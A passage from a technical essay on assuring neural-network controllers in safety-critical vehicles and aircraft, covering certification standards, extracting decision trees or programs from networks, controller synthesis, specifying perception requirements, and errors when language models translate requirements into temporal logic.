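The study describes both demands as problematic from level C upwards. Its suggested substitutes include measuring which neurons the tests activate, watching for unusual neuron activity during operation, and running dissimilar components side by side so that each needs only level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) used the last approach, aiming for level C with two different networks. EASA might not accept this approach, since Issue 02 rules out lowering the level of items inside a machine-learning component.

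The level D evidence also has weaknesses. The team used failures on the test images to decide what to fix and reported no final test on images that had played no part in those decisions, although EASA warns about this. They used the real frames first for testing and later for further training, and it isn't clear whether the 99 per cent score was measured before or after that training. Even 50 successes on 50 independent real images would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

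The requirement is also questionable. The team calls its measure precision, but defines it as the share of the signs present that the network finds. A network that reported extra signs everywhere would score no worse on the main test, though it would fail some of the robustness tests. Peer reviewers checked this requirement for accuracy and consistency and approved it. The study was meant to demonstrate a concept, and a real applicant would need far more data. But it shows how a project can formally meet an objective with weak evidence.

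### Can a sound process show that the product is safe?

Critics object that a team can follow every step and still produce a dangerous network. Two teams could use the same plan and the same data, start training from different random values, and end up with networks that fail in different situations. Their records would look almost identical. The objection applies to ordinary software too, but a reviewer can compare ordinary code with the requirements, whereas for a trained network the reviewer has only weights and test results.

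Much of what SAE International and EUROCAE said about product safety in their 2025 presentation concerns the limits of the standard. Engineers still have to assess hazards for the whole system, and they can't use the standard if that assessment assigns a level higher than C. The standard also bans learning in service, which removes another source of uncertainty. These limits reduce the harm a missed fault can do, which is reasonable for a device that reads signs aloud. But they aren't evidence that the process finds faults, and they exclude any controller whose failure could be catastrophic.

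The committee also argues that safety in machine learning amounts to performance at set thresholds. This answers the criticism that the approach is only paperwork, because a network has to pass tests before approval and, under EASA's process, again on the final hardware. But a threshold usually limits an average. Suppose a sign reader misses 5 per cent of images and takes ten images of each sign. If the misses were independent, it would miss all ten images of a sign about once in ten trillion signs. If it misses the same 5 per cent of signs every time, perhaps because of their shape or a shadow, it will miss one sign in twenty with the same overall score. A small share of unsafe choices was also enough to make Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller crash.

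EASA's framework allows for cases where learning assurance isn't enough. A separate part covers the risk that remains when developers can't understand the black box well enough, and a run-time check is one way to reduce that risk. How much the process evidence matters therefore depends on what else is available. For the camera network that estimates distance, tests on well-chosen data are the main evidence. For the highway agent, a monitor or a proof can rule out unsafe actions that a good average score would hide.

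## The case that the workflow does not extend, and that the controller should be readable

Run-time checks, network proofs and process records all leave an unreadable network in the car. Some engineers object that the workflow gives assurance only because people can read what it produces at every stage. They think a safety-critical controller should therefore be readable too, for example a decision tree, a short program or a small automaton. Another option is to compute the controller directly from the specification, without training.

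### Where the chain of refinement ends

The workflow links the description to the code through refinement, which carries proofs from each model to the next, and through review, since people can inspect every model along the way. Review matters because a proof can't reveal that a requirement is missing. A programmer who reads the final guard may notice behaviour that satisfies every formula but is still wrong.

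Training breaks both links. The weights come from an optimisation over rewards or examples, not from adding detail to the model above. Reviewers can't compare the result with that model either, because the network has no guards or named variables. They can review which measurements go in and which actions come out, but not how the network maps one to the other.

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) identify the same problem in aviation, where standards require a correct and complete specification for each component, refined from the system's requirements. Engineers usually can't write one for a network. Instead they have a set of examples, each giving the right output for a single input. Examples for gaps of 60 m and 70 m don't specify what a car should do at 65 m. Even if engineers could specify the network completely, training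 would not guarantee that it met the specification. Clavière and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove that a network behaves exactly as expected, because the network does not in fact behave that way.

Their remedy is to prove the whole closed loop safe and leave the network unspecified. Critics who want readable controllers accept the diagnosis but not the remedy. They can point out that the problem is still open. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural controllers a major barrier to deployment. For the single-lane highway, an engineer can also write a very simple rule that brakes when the gap is no larger than the safe distance and otherwise drives at the speed limit, so critics can ask supporters of a network to explain what it adds.

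### Why a later explanation is not enough

One compromise is to keep the network and add an explanation of it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against this for uses such as parole and healthcare. The explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the simpler model always matched the black box, it could replace it. Otherwise, some explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. For a car making one decision per second, that would mean about six wrong explanations a minute.

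An explanation can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a driving network might brake because the closing speed is high, while the explanation attributes the braking to a short gap, because the two often occur together. An engineer who trusted the explanation would wrongly expect the car to drop back when it follows another car too closely at the same speed. After a crash, the engineer would have to troubleshoot both the network and the model used to explain it.

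Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, a readable model need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

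The ABZ agents also receive meaningful features, such as positions and speeds. But these examples all involve prediction, where an error in one case doesn't affect the next. A controller's action affects the situation it faces a second later, so small errors can accumulate. Evidence about prediction therefore doesn't settle the question for control.

### Extracting a decision tree from the network

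A decision tree consists of tests such as "gap below 40 m", and each result leads to another test or to an action. The obvious way to get a tree from a network is to record the network driving and train the tree to copy it. But a small mistake by the tree may put the car in situations that the network never got into, so the recording has no examples of them.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER, which works in rounds:

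1. Run the current controller and record the situations it meets. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Compute the network's action for each situation, and add these pairs to all those from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the collection, favouring situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on this set and start the next round.

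At the end, VIPER keeps the best of the trees. Step 3 weights each situation by the network's estimate of future reward for the best action minus its estimate for the worst. Suppose that on an empty road the network values accelerating at 10, idling at 9.9 and braking at 9.8. Close behind another car, it values braking at 8, idling at 3 and accelerating at −20. The weights are 0.2 and 28, so VIPER draws the second situation 140 times as often, and the tree uses most of its tests where mistakes matter. For the video game Pong, VIPER found a tree with 769 nodes (tests and actions together) that plays perfectly. Without the weights, the same procedure needed 7,967 nodes. Even so, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't have the best balance between size and performance.

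Bastani and colleagues wanted small trees mainly because they are easy to verify. In a simplified Pong with one paddle and a wall, they extracted a tree of 31 nodes that scored perfectly in tests. They then tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The solver found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge and the paddle oscillates, so it may miss the ball. They examined the case by hand, found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad, and added one test at the top of the tree to correct it. The proof then succeeded in under five seconds.

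The critics want this kind of repair, but the extraction had introduced the fault, which was not in the original network. The final proof covers the repaired tree, and Bastani and colleagues say they can't know whether the network has other faults. Engineers who want to rely on the proof have to install the tree and accept any loss in performance.

That loss depends on the task. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189, a loss of 4 per cent, but the tree had 9,757 nodes. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied networks trained by several standard methods into trees with at most 1,024 leaves, the end points that hold the actions.

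| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walk on two legs) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly match the networks on the simple tasks, and the tree does better on LunarLander, but they lose 44 and 54 per cent of the reward on the two running and walking tasks. In a larger study, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) extracted about 40,000 small controllers from trained networks. These controllers almost always matched the networks on classic control tasks, but on average did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved the game Seaquest, whose state consists of 180 numbers.

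A tree with a thousand leaves is hardly readable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace which tests led a VIPER tree to an action, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. Ringer and Tokic therefore prune their trees, removing rarely used branches and rerunning the controller to check that the reward stays acceptable. For CartPole, they pruned the tree to six leaves without loss. For a version of LunarLander with continuous engine thrust, a tree with 32 leaves kept 78 per cent of the network's reward, compared with 90 per cent for the full tree.

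Engineers can avoid the loss of fidelity by converting the network exactly. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) turns the on and off states of a ReLU network's units into the branches of a decision tree, leaving out combinations that can't occur. The tree chooses the same action as the network for every input, so a proof about the tree also holds for the network, which engineers can then install.

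On one benchmark, an underpowered car that has to climb a hill, this made verification up to 21 times faster. But the method doesn't scale far. For a network with a single hidden unit, checking all the car's decisions in one calculation took Chang and colleagues more than 60,000 seconds once there were more than 38 decisions for the network, or more than 64 for the tree. They reached 200 decisions by checking a few at a time. The possible size of the tree also grows steeply with the number of inputs. Their networks had two or four, while a multi-lane ABZ agent observes its own car and four others. Each test in an exact tree can involve a weighted sum of all the inputs, which makes the tree hard to read. So for all but the smallest networks, engineers have to choose between an exact tree and a readable one that differs from the network.

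### Writing the controller as a program

Large language models can produce a readable controller without first training a network. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, had a model write programs for LunarLander, tested them in simulation, and returned the best ones to the model with statistics on how they failed. After about 200 requests, they had a 59-line Python function. It divides the descent into three phases by altitude, with rules such as firing the main engine if the craft is falling too fast.

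They compared the program with a network trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on about the same number of simulated steps. The program earned 67 per cent of the network's average reward, but landed successfully in 70 per cent of attempts, against 60 per cent for the network. They scored candidate programs on ten landings each, and if the final comparison also used ten, the difference in successful landings is one.

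The code does make review easy. In the simplified version that Guo and colleagues print, the rules for the lowest phase never check whether the craft is tilted. A reviewer can notice this in a minute and ask whether the full program handles it. If the controller were a network, someone would have to think to test for this.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a readable repair. Its Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current position, and the paddle kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to where the ball would be five steps later and narrowed the tolerance around it, and the score rose from −8 to +18. The paper's programs beat PPO networks trained for 20 million steps on three of six Atari games and lost on the other three, including Pong.

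These controllers did worse on some simulated robots. The humanoid ended up 0.44 m behind its starting point and earned its reward mostly by staying upright. They are also only partly readable. The language model writes meaningful terms, such as the tilt of the body, but a numerical search sets the weights that turn those terms into motor commands.

The closest evidence for the highway case is *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose controllers choose among the same five actions as the ABZ agents. One language model writes driving tactics in ordinary language, each with a condition and a priority. A second turns them into a decision tree in Python. After a collision, a third decides whether the fault lies in the tactics or in the code. This resembles the old workflow, in which people revise the description and the implementation in light of each other, but it lacks the formal model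 and the proofs in between.

On a four-lane highway, runs using the rules lasted an average of 25 seconds, compared with 11 for a PPO network, but the network was a weak baseline because it had only 90,000 steps of training. In the densest traffic, the rules averaged less than 14 seconds. The time limit can't explain such short runs, because runs in lighter traffic lasted longer. The readable controller must therefore often have got into danger. The rules also became harder to follow as traffic increased. In a separate test with an aggressive driving style, the tree's depth rose from 10 to 34.

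Supporters also claim that programs work better than networks in situations outside their training. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) finds that part of this advantage came from unequal comparisons. The programs had received only the few relevant inputs, and in some cases the gap disappeared once the networks received equally sparse inputs.

When the controller is itself a program, rather than a network that a program approximates, any proof about the program would apply to the controller that drives the car. A short program also makes a proof easier to attempt, but Guo and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues tested their programs without proving them safe.

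### Inferring an automaton from observed behaviour

Some controllers need memory. For example, once a car has begun to change lanes, its controller should take that into account in its next decision. A recurrent network keeps its memory in a list of numbers that it updates at each step. An automaton has a finite set of states and a table that gives the action and next state for each combination of state and observation. Automata learning tries to reconstruct such a table from recorded behaviour, so it needs only input-output access.

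The Alergia algorithm starts with a tree of all the recorded sequences, then merges points from which the behaviour continues in statistically similar ways. If a car always completes a lane change the same way, whatever happened before it, Alergia merges the different histories into a single state, which a reader could label "changing lanes".

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Alergia to recurrent networks to produce an automaton whose decisions match the network's as closely as possible on sampled runs. Even on those runs, the two may disagree, so a proof about the automaton does not cover the network. If they agreed on all of 10,000 independent decisions, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on their disagreement rate would still be about 3 in 10,000, or about one disagreement an hour at one decision per second.

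*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) states that such a proof would carry over to the network if the extracted graph is stable, meaning that the extraction would return the same graph no matter what further valid runs the engineers added. The argument is by induction. The network and the graph start in matching states, and equal inputs lead to equal actions and matching next states, so they never diverge. But no finite set of recordings can establish stability, because it also depends on the runs that nobody has recorded yet.

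### Computing the controller from the specification

In controller synthesis, engineers supply a model of the plant and a formal specification, and an algorithm computes a controller that satisfies it. Yin, Gao and Yu (2024), in *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, give a typical specification for a robot:

F Goal ∧ G ¬Bad

F means "eventually" and G means "always", so the robot must eventually reach its goal and always avoid bad regions. A common method divides the continuous states into finitely many cells and solves a game against the environment, much as for a shield. Unlike a shield, which leaves several safe actions open, synthesis selects actions that also achieve the goal. Every run of the modelled system is guaranteed to satisfy the formula, whatever the environment does. This guarantee covers the controller itself because no network is involved.

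These controllers are often very large. *Correct-by-Design Synthesis of Neural Network Controllers* (van der Velden, 2020) describes their main drawback as being huge look-up tables, with an entry for every state from which the specification is achievable. Suppose a table for the single-lane highway covers gaps up to 200 m in steps of 0.5 m, and both cars' speeds up to 40 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s. The table has 400 × 80 × 80 entries, or 2.56 million. Adding a second car ahead, with its own gap and speed, multiplies this by 32,000, to about 82 billion.

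Engineers give up such tables because they can take too much memory. The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu originally chose its advice from tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. The 45 networks that approximate them need about 3 megabytes, but Clavière and colleagues note that this smaller version came without a proof that it prevents collisions. Van der Velden alternates between training a network and verifying it on the finite model of the plant. The resulting network is compact and proven correct, but it is unreadable, like the ACAS Xu networks.

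*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) combines extraction with synthesis. It first extracts a decision tree that approximates a learned controller, then synthesises a new controller that provably satisfies the specification and otherwise follows the tree as closely as possible. If the tree misrepresents the learned controller, the new controller may perform worse, but it still meets the specification.

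Synthesis therefore continues the workflow most faithfully, but it needs a complete formal specification and a plant model small enough to search. It can't be used for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian in an image, because nobody can write the specification.

### Does an unreadable level break the chain?

Defenders of networks have a good argument that a trained controller can refine the control envelope. Prebet and colleagues proved for the highway that a controller that may do anything, followed by a check on its actions, refines the envelope. With VerSAILLE, engineers can show that a trained network refines it without the check. In both cases, the chain of refinement continues past the interface. Clavière and colleagues are right that engineers can't derive a network step by step from the requirements, but refinement concerns only what the lower level does, not how engineers arrived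 at it.

Ordinary projects also contain levels that hardly anyone reads. Programmers rarely inspect the machine code that a compiler produces, and no reviewer works through all 23,000 proof obligations of an automatic train pilot, so engineers rely on tools for both. A synthesised table with millions of entries is no more readable than a network, yet its guarantee is as strong as any in this field. The highway rules of Zeng and colleagues are readable but still led to dangerous situations. Readability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety proof, and the argument fails if it is meant to show that the workflow stops at the network.

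The case for a readable controller holds up better as an argument about review. A proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. The ABZ base agent slows to a stop when no car is in view, which is compatible with "no collisions". A reviewer could find the line responsible for this in a program, but would have to run a network in the right situation and notice the behavior. That is easy for an empty road and much harder for a rare combination of speeds and gaps.

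It is less certain how much review a readable controller allows. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations, but they also cite the argument that a compact network can be easier to read as a whole than a very deep tree. They measure readability by a program's size and running time. Ringer and Tokic count leaves and call for studies with readers. A better test would be to plant faults in controllers of different sizes and count the faults that reviewers find.

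The other real loss is diagnosis after a failure. The toy car's network, v = −max(0, p − 2), is small enough to read. When the time between decisions, T, is two seconds, a car starting from 10 m reverses at 8 m/s and crashes. An engineer can see from the formula that the speed doesn't depend on T. Dividing the speed by T fixes the fault, because the car then stops at the 2 m mark. If thousands of weights produced the same behaviour, engineers could still read the position and speed in the log and recompute every number inside the network, but they would find no term to correct and would have to retrain it.

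An envelope lets investigators explain part of a failure. If a car with a proven monitor crashes, they know that one of the proof's assumptions was false, perhaps about braking power, a sensor or timing, and they can look for it without examining the network's internals. They still can't say why the network proposed an unsafe action, or whether it will do so again in a similar situation.

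## Can the description say what the learned part must do?

Monitors, proofs and code reviews all compare a controller with a written condition, so someone has to be able to write that condition. Engineers can do this for following distance, because the safe-distance formula turns "no collisions" into a numerical inequality that they can check any action against. Nobody has a comparable formula for a network that has to recognise pedestrians.

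Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, wrote requirements of both kinds for a car that parks itself. One of them concerns the planned path. For every point p on the path and every object o,

|p − position(o)| ≥ d_safety

Another concerns the object detector. For every object y in the world,

pedestrian(y) ∧ distance(y) ≤ X → detected(y)

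where detected(y) means that the detector reports a pedestrian within a small distance ε of y.

Evaluating the two formulas takes different information, though they look equally precise. Positions are numbers that a radar can measure with a known error. The term pedestrian(y) refers to what is really there, which the car can learn only from the detector itself. A run-time monitor would need a second, reliable list of pedestrians, and a car that had one wouldn't need the detector. A network verifier has a similar problem, since it would need a definition of which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem: the terms of a logical specification need a meaning in the component's inputs, and single pixels don't provide one.

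The ABZ agents avoid the difficulty because the simulator gives them positions and speeds directly. The difficulty returns when those values have to come from a camera.

Engineers have several partial substitutes. The most common is the set of labelled images that learning assurance relies on. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes this set as an implicit specification that nobody knows how to state in a formal language. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) makes one part of it exact by defining a detection as safe if the box that the network draws strictly contains the box that a person drew around the pedestrian. Engineers can test this only on labelled images, and a detector that always drew its box around nearly the whole picture would pass almost every time.

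Other substitutes need no labels. When an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, its sensors had detected her, but the perception system kept changing its classification of her and so couldn't predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the crash to argue for a formal language about perception outputs. A rule that a tracked object must keep its class from one frame to the next refers only to outputs, so a monitor can enforce it. This rule would have caught the fault in Tempe, but it wouldn't catch a network that consistently classified a pedestrian as a signpost.

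Listing the conditions under which detection must work doesn't fully specify the learned part either. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* that writing a requirement for every way a camera image can degrade becomes unmanageably complex and still leaves gaps.

### Placing the requirement on the whole system

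A description can avoid the word "pedestrian" by placing requirements on the vehicle instead of the network. The software company MathWorks does something similar for ACAS Xu, a set of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Its *Define and Verify AI System Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* requires that two aircraft never collide from any of nine starting configurations. Each configuration is tested in a simulated flight where the aircraft must stay at least 500 feet apart, and all nine pass.

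MathWorks' *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* gives the networks separate, weaker requirements. Some require a particular structure of 45 networks, each with five inputs and five outputs. The other 186 come from the standard ACAS Xu properties. MathWorks counts these as "implemented" because it considers the networks large enough to be capable of meeting them, then tests whether they do, and some fail. For example, one property forbids a network to rank "clear of conflict" last when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, but one network does so for an aircraft almost 56,000 feet away.

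The system therefore passes all its tests even though its networks fail some of theirs. Nine simulated encounters don't show how the system would behave in others, and a strange ranking at 56,000 feet may never endanger anyone. The example lacks an argument that connects the network level to the system level. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) identifies the same gap in safety cases for automated driving and offers a template for filling it.

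A simple calculation shows what such an argument could look like. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s², and needs to stop for a stationary pedestrian who comes into view 30 m ahead. Braking takes 10 m, so the car can travel for 20 m, or two seconds, before it must brake. At ten frames a second, the detector can miss the pedestrian in 20 consecutive frames. The braking distance therefore lets us replace "always detect pedestrians" with "detect a pedestrian within two seconds of the pedestrian coming into view", which is far easier to meet.

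### Deriving the network's requirement automatically

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) presents an automatic way to derive the requirement on the network from the requirement on the whole system. The example is again a taxiing aircraft, with a 24-layer network that uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

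Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the camera and the network out of the model and let the network's estimates take any value. That leaves the controller and the aircraft's motion, both of which engineers can model. An algorithm marks the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far, then works backwards to find every estimate that would lead there before the network produces another. The result is an automaton that allows all other sequences of estimates. They call it the weakest assumption because it excludes no network that would keep the aircraft safe. It resembles a shield, but it restricts the network's estimates rather than the controller's actions.

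In the coarsest version of the model, the aircraft can be left of the line, near it or right of it, and can point left, straight ahead or right. Suppose it is on the right and pointing right. Going straight takes it off the taxiway, and turning further right breaks the limit on the angle, so it has to turn left. The controller turns left in response to three estimates:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading | Correct? |
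|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes |
| Right | Straight | Wrong heading |
| Centre | Right | Wrong position |

The derived requirement is that the network should give any one of the three safe estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues also ran the network on 11,108 images to measure how often it errs. For an aircraft in this situation, it gets the position band right 60 per cent of the time and the heading band 52 per cent. If the errors are independent, as their model assumes, the network gets both right only 31 per cent of the time, but gives one of the three safe estimates 74 per cent of the time. The weaker requirement therefore more than halves the failures, but the network still fails about a quarter of the time in a situation where a mistake puts the aircraft on the grass.

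Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network meets the assumption, because nobody can model the camera and every condition it may meet. They propose using the assumption as a run-time monitor instead. The monitor can refer only to estimates, since the aircraft doesn't know its true position. The automaton for the coarse model has seven states, against 99 for the controller and aircraft together. Its states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach, so the monitor in effect works out where the aircraft must be from its starting point and the commands since. If the real aircraft skids, that calculation is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

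The method can handle finer detail. With 303 possible estimates, the automaton has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute. The method is limited more by how often the monitor intervenes. The probability that the network violates the assumption at some point tends to 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. Whenever that happens, an aircraft can stop on a taxiway but not in the air.

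*Perception contracts* are a more recent variant. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a contract as a bound on the network's estimates that is wide enough to contain its actual outputs in at least part of the environment, and narrow enough to keep the whole system safe. The controller acts on the riskiest state within the bound. In the earlier highway example, accelerating was safe only when the gap was above 65 m. If the network estimates 70 m and the contract allows an error of 10 m, the car must act as if the gap were 60 m, so it doesn't accelerate.

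This works well when an estimate is off by some amount, but if a detector misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no estimate to put a margin around. Someone also has to show that the bound holds on images nobody has collected, a coverage problem that also arises in learning assurance.

Bensalem and colleagues take a less ambitious approach. They leave the network's interior out of their specifications and treat its outputs as events, such as "stop sign, probability 0.9", that can be used in ordinary temporal logic. Engineers can then write precise rules for everything downstream of the network, but the formulas don't cover whether there was actually a stop sign.

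### From ordinary language to a formula

Even where a formula exists, someone has to translate the sentence into it, and experts make mistakes too. In one example from Bensalem and colleagues, the English reading is that a moving car can't have seen a stop sign within the past 0.3 seconds. The formula beside it instead forbids a car from still moving more than 0.3 seconds after it identified a sign, if it hasn't stopped since. A car moving 0.1 seconds after seeing the sign therefore breaks the English rule but satisfies the formula, and the reverse is true of a car that drove past the sign a minute ago without stopping. They probably meant the formula.

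Language models now do much of this translation in experiments. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on translating 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Only 49 formulas (44 per cent) were correct. The model found 98.5 per cent of the basic facts the formulas needed but often combined them incorrectly. In one requirement, "will" meant that a mode would eventually set an output, but the model's formula required it immediately. In another, the model treated "unless" as a plain negation when it meant "until". Ma, Wen and colleagues call these errors silent failures because the formulas are valid logic and tools report no error.

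Their own method has the model break each sentence into a tree of conditions and time spans, from which fixed rules build the formula. That raised accuracy to 88 per cent. The remaining errors came from vague sentences, such as one that asks for an action "as soon as possible". This logic can't express explicit deadlines, such as a response within five seconds, so the test set left out requirements that contain them, even though a driving controller has many.

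In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six newer models, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but the errors are still informative. Some formulas had more than one error.

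| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement missing | 32 |
| Badly formulated basic statement | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Expected temporal operator missing | 18 |
| Invalid syntax | 2 |

Almost none of these would stop a tool from accepting the formula. The worst result, 17 per cent, was for a short requirement that allows manual override except under two named conditions. A typical answer was "if neither condition holds, override is permitted next". This formula, though it looks right, lets the system permit override when one of the conditions holds, because the "if" part is then false and the whole formula is true whether or not override is permitted.

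Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Event-B Agent*, also used GPT-5 to produce whole models. It planned a chain of refinements, wrote an Event-B model for each step, ran the provers, and repaired the model or the proof when an obligation failed. On 27 systems, this method discharged 97.9 per cent of the proof obligations and fulfilled 93.8 per cent of the requirements, in about 74 minutes per system. That is remarkable given how much effort such models have always taken. But the input was easier to work from than a real description. Many of the systems are textbook examples, for which Wang and colleagues wrote the requirements themselves, and some requirements already read almost like code ("if i ≠ n and f(i) < f(j), update j"). The count of fulfilled requirements also starts from GPT-5's own labels for which requirement each part of the Event-B model represents.

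Wang and colleagues give an example of a faulty model in which the model checker reported no error. A rival tool modelled a search for the smallest value of a function. The model set two variables to 3 at the start and never changed one of them, so the search could finish only if the smallest value happened to be 3.

### Why cheap proofs don't help with a wrong formula

Suppose the highway description requires the car to brake whenever the gap is no larger than the safe distance d, and someone reverses the implication:

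intended: always (gap ≤ d → brake)

written: always (brake → gap ≤ d)

A car that never brakes satisfies the second formula, and a prover will correctly confirm this. If engineers then use the formula to accept or retrain a network, they'll select for the wrong behaviour.

According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. They suit this work because nobody has to trust them. A small checking program rejects every incorrect proof, so a model can keep guessing until a proof passes. No such program exists for specifications. *Intent Formalization* (2026) says the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

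The best measurement of the imbalance comes from general software. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) took 500 real bug reports with known fixes and built a formal specification for each. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85 per cent of the bugs unaided. It fixed 84 to 86 per cent when it had to write its own specification and verify its fix against it, and about 95 per cent when it was given a correct specification. The model could evidently write the code and the proofs but lacked a correct specification to prove them against.

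Only 56 per cent of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the failures were omissions, where the specification was right about the functions it covered but didn't constrain other necessary behaviour. In the highway case, the equivalent would be a perfect rule for the car ahead and no rule for the one alongside. The auditors were language models too, so the 56 per cent is an estimate. But they rejected 92 per cent of the specifications behind failed fixes, compared with 51 per cent of those behind successful ones, without seeing which fixes had worked.

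Attempting a proof sometimes exposes a bad specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for verified programs, found 21 problems whose official specification did not match the description. It also found that proof attempts exposed some defects that an equivalence check had missed in machine-written specifications. This helps when the mistake makes the proof fail, but the reversed braking rule makes the proof easier.

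### Can people check the formulas fast enough?

Reading formulas is a poor way to validate them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that met the specification would win. They were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing among the three possible answers. They tended to approve specifications, and most answers were wrong when a specification allowed losing plans, which is the dangerous case in safety work. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but were overconfident. Showing the specification as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference, so a controller that is easy to read may not be easy to check.

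Professionals report similar trouble. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), conducted at Bosch, 51 per cent of participants said inconsistent formal specifications were hard to identify. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) adds that a property can pass the usual automatic checks and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic.

People judge examples more easily than formulas, which is why animation has a place in the workflow. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes using examples to choose between translations. A language model lists several readings of a sentence in restricted English. A tool finds a run of the system that one reading allows and another forbids, and the engineer then decides whether that run is acceptable. For the stop sign, a driving instructor could decide whether a car may still be moving 0.1 seconds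 after it detects the sign. Each answer rules out at least one reading, so n readings take at most n − 1 questions. The team can keep the runs as validation obligations and replay them later. If the right reading is not on the list, the procedure can still end with one reading, which will be wrong. The proposal includes no measurements.

It is less clear how long such checking takes. The engineers in the study by Ma, Wen and colleagues used a diagram to correct all 13 wrong formulas within ten minutes, but reference answers already existed, so this measures the time needed to repair errors, not to discover them. Event-B Agent needs little more than an hour for a whole model, so domain experts would have to validate each model about as quickly to keep pace. But they don't have to repeat the work for every retrained network, because the requirements stay the same.

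*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an easily overlooked mistake in requirements with probabilities. Suppose an aircraft must detect an incursion, such as another vehicle on its runway, with a probability above 0.99. If the probability applies to the whole sentence "if there is an incursion, the aircraft detects it", and incursions happen on one take-off in a thousand, a detector that never reports anything meets the requirement, because the sentence is true with probability 0.999. The probability has to apply to the detection alone, and the paper's tool puts it there.

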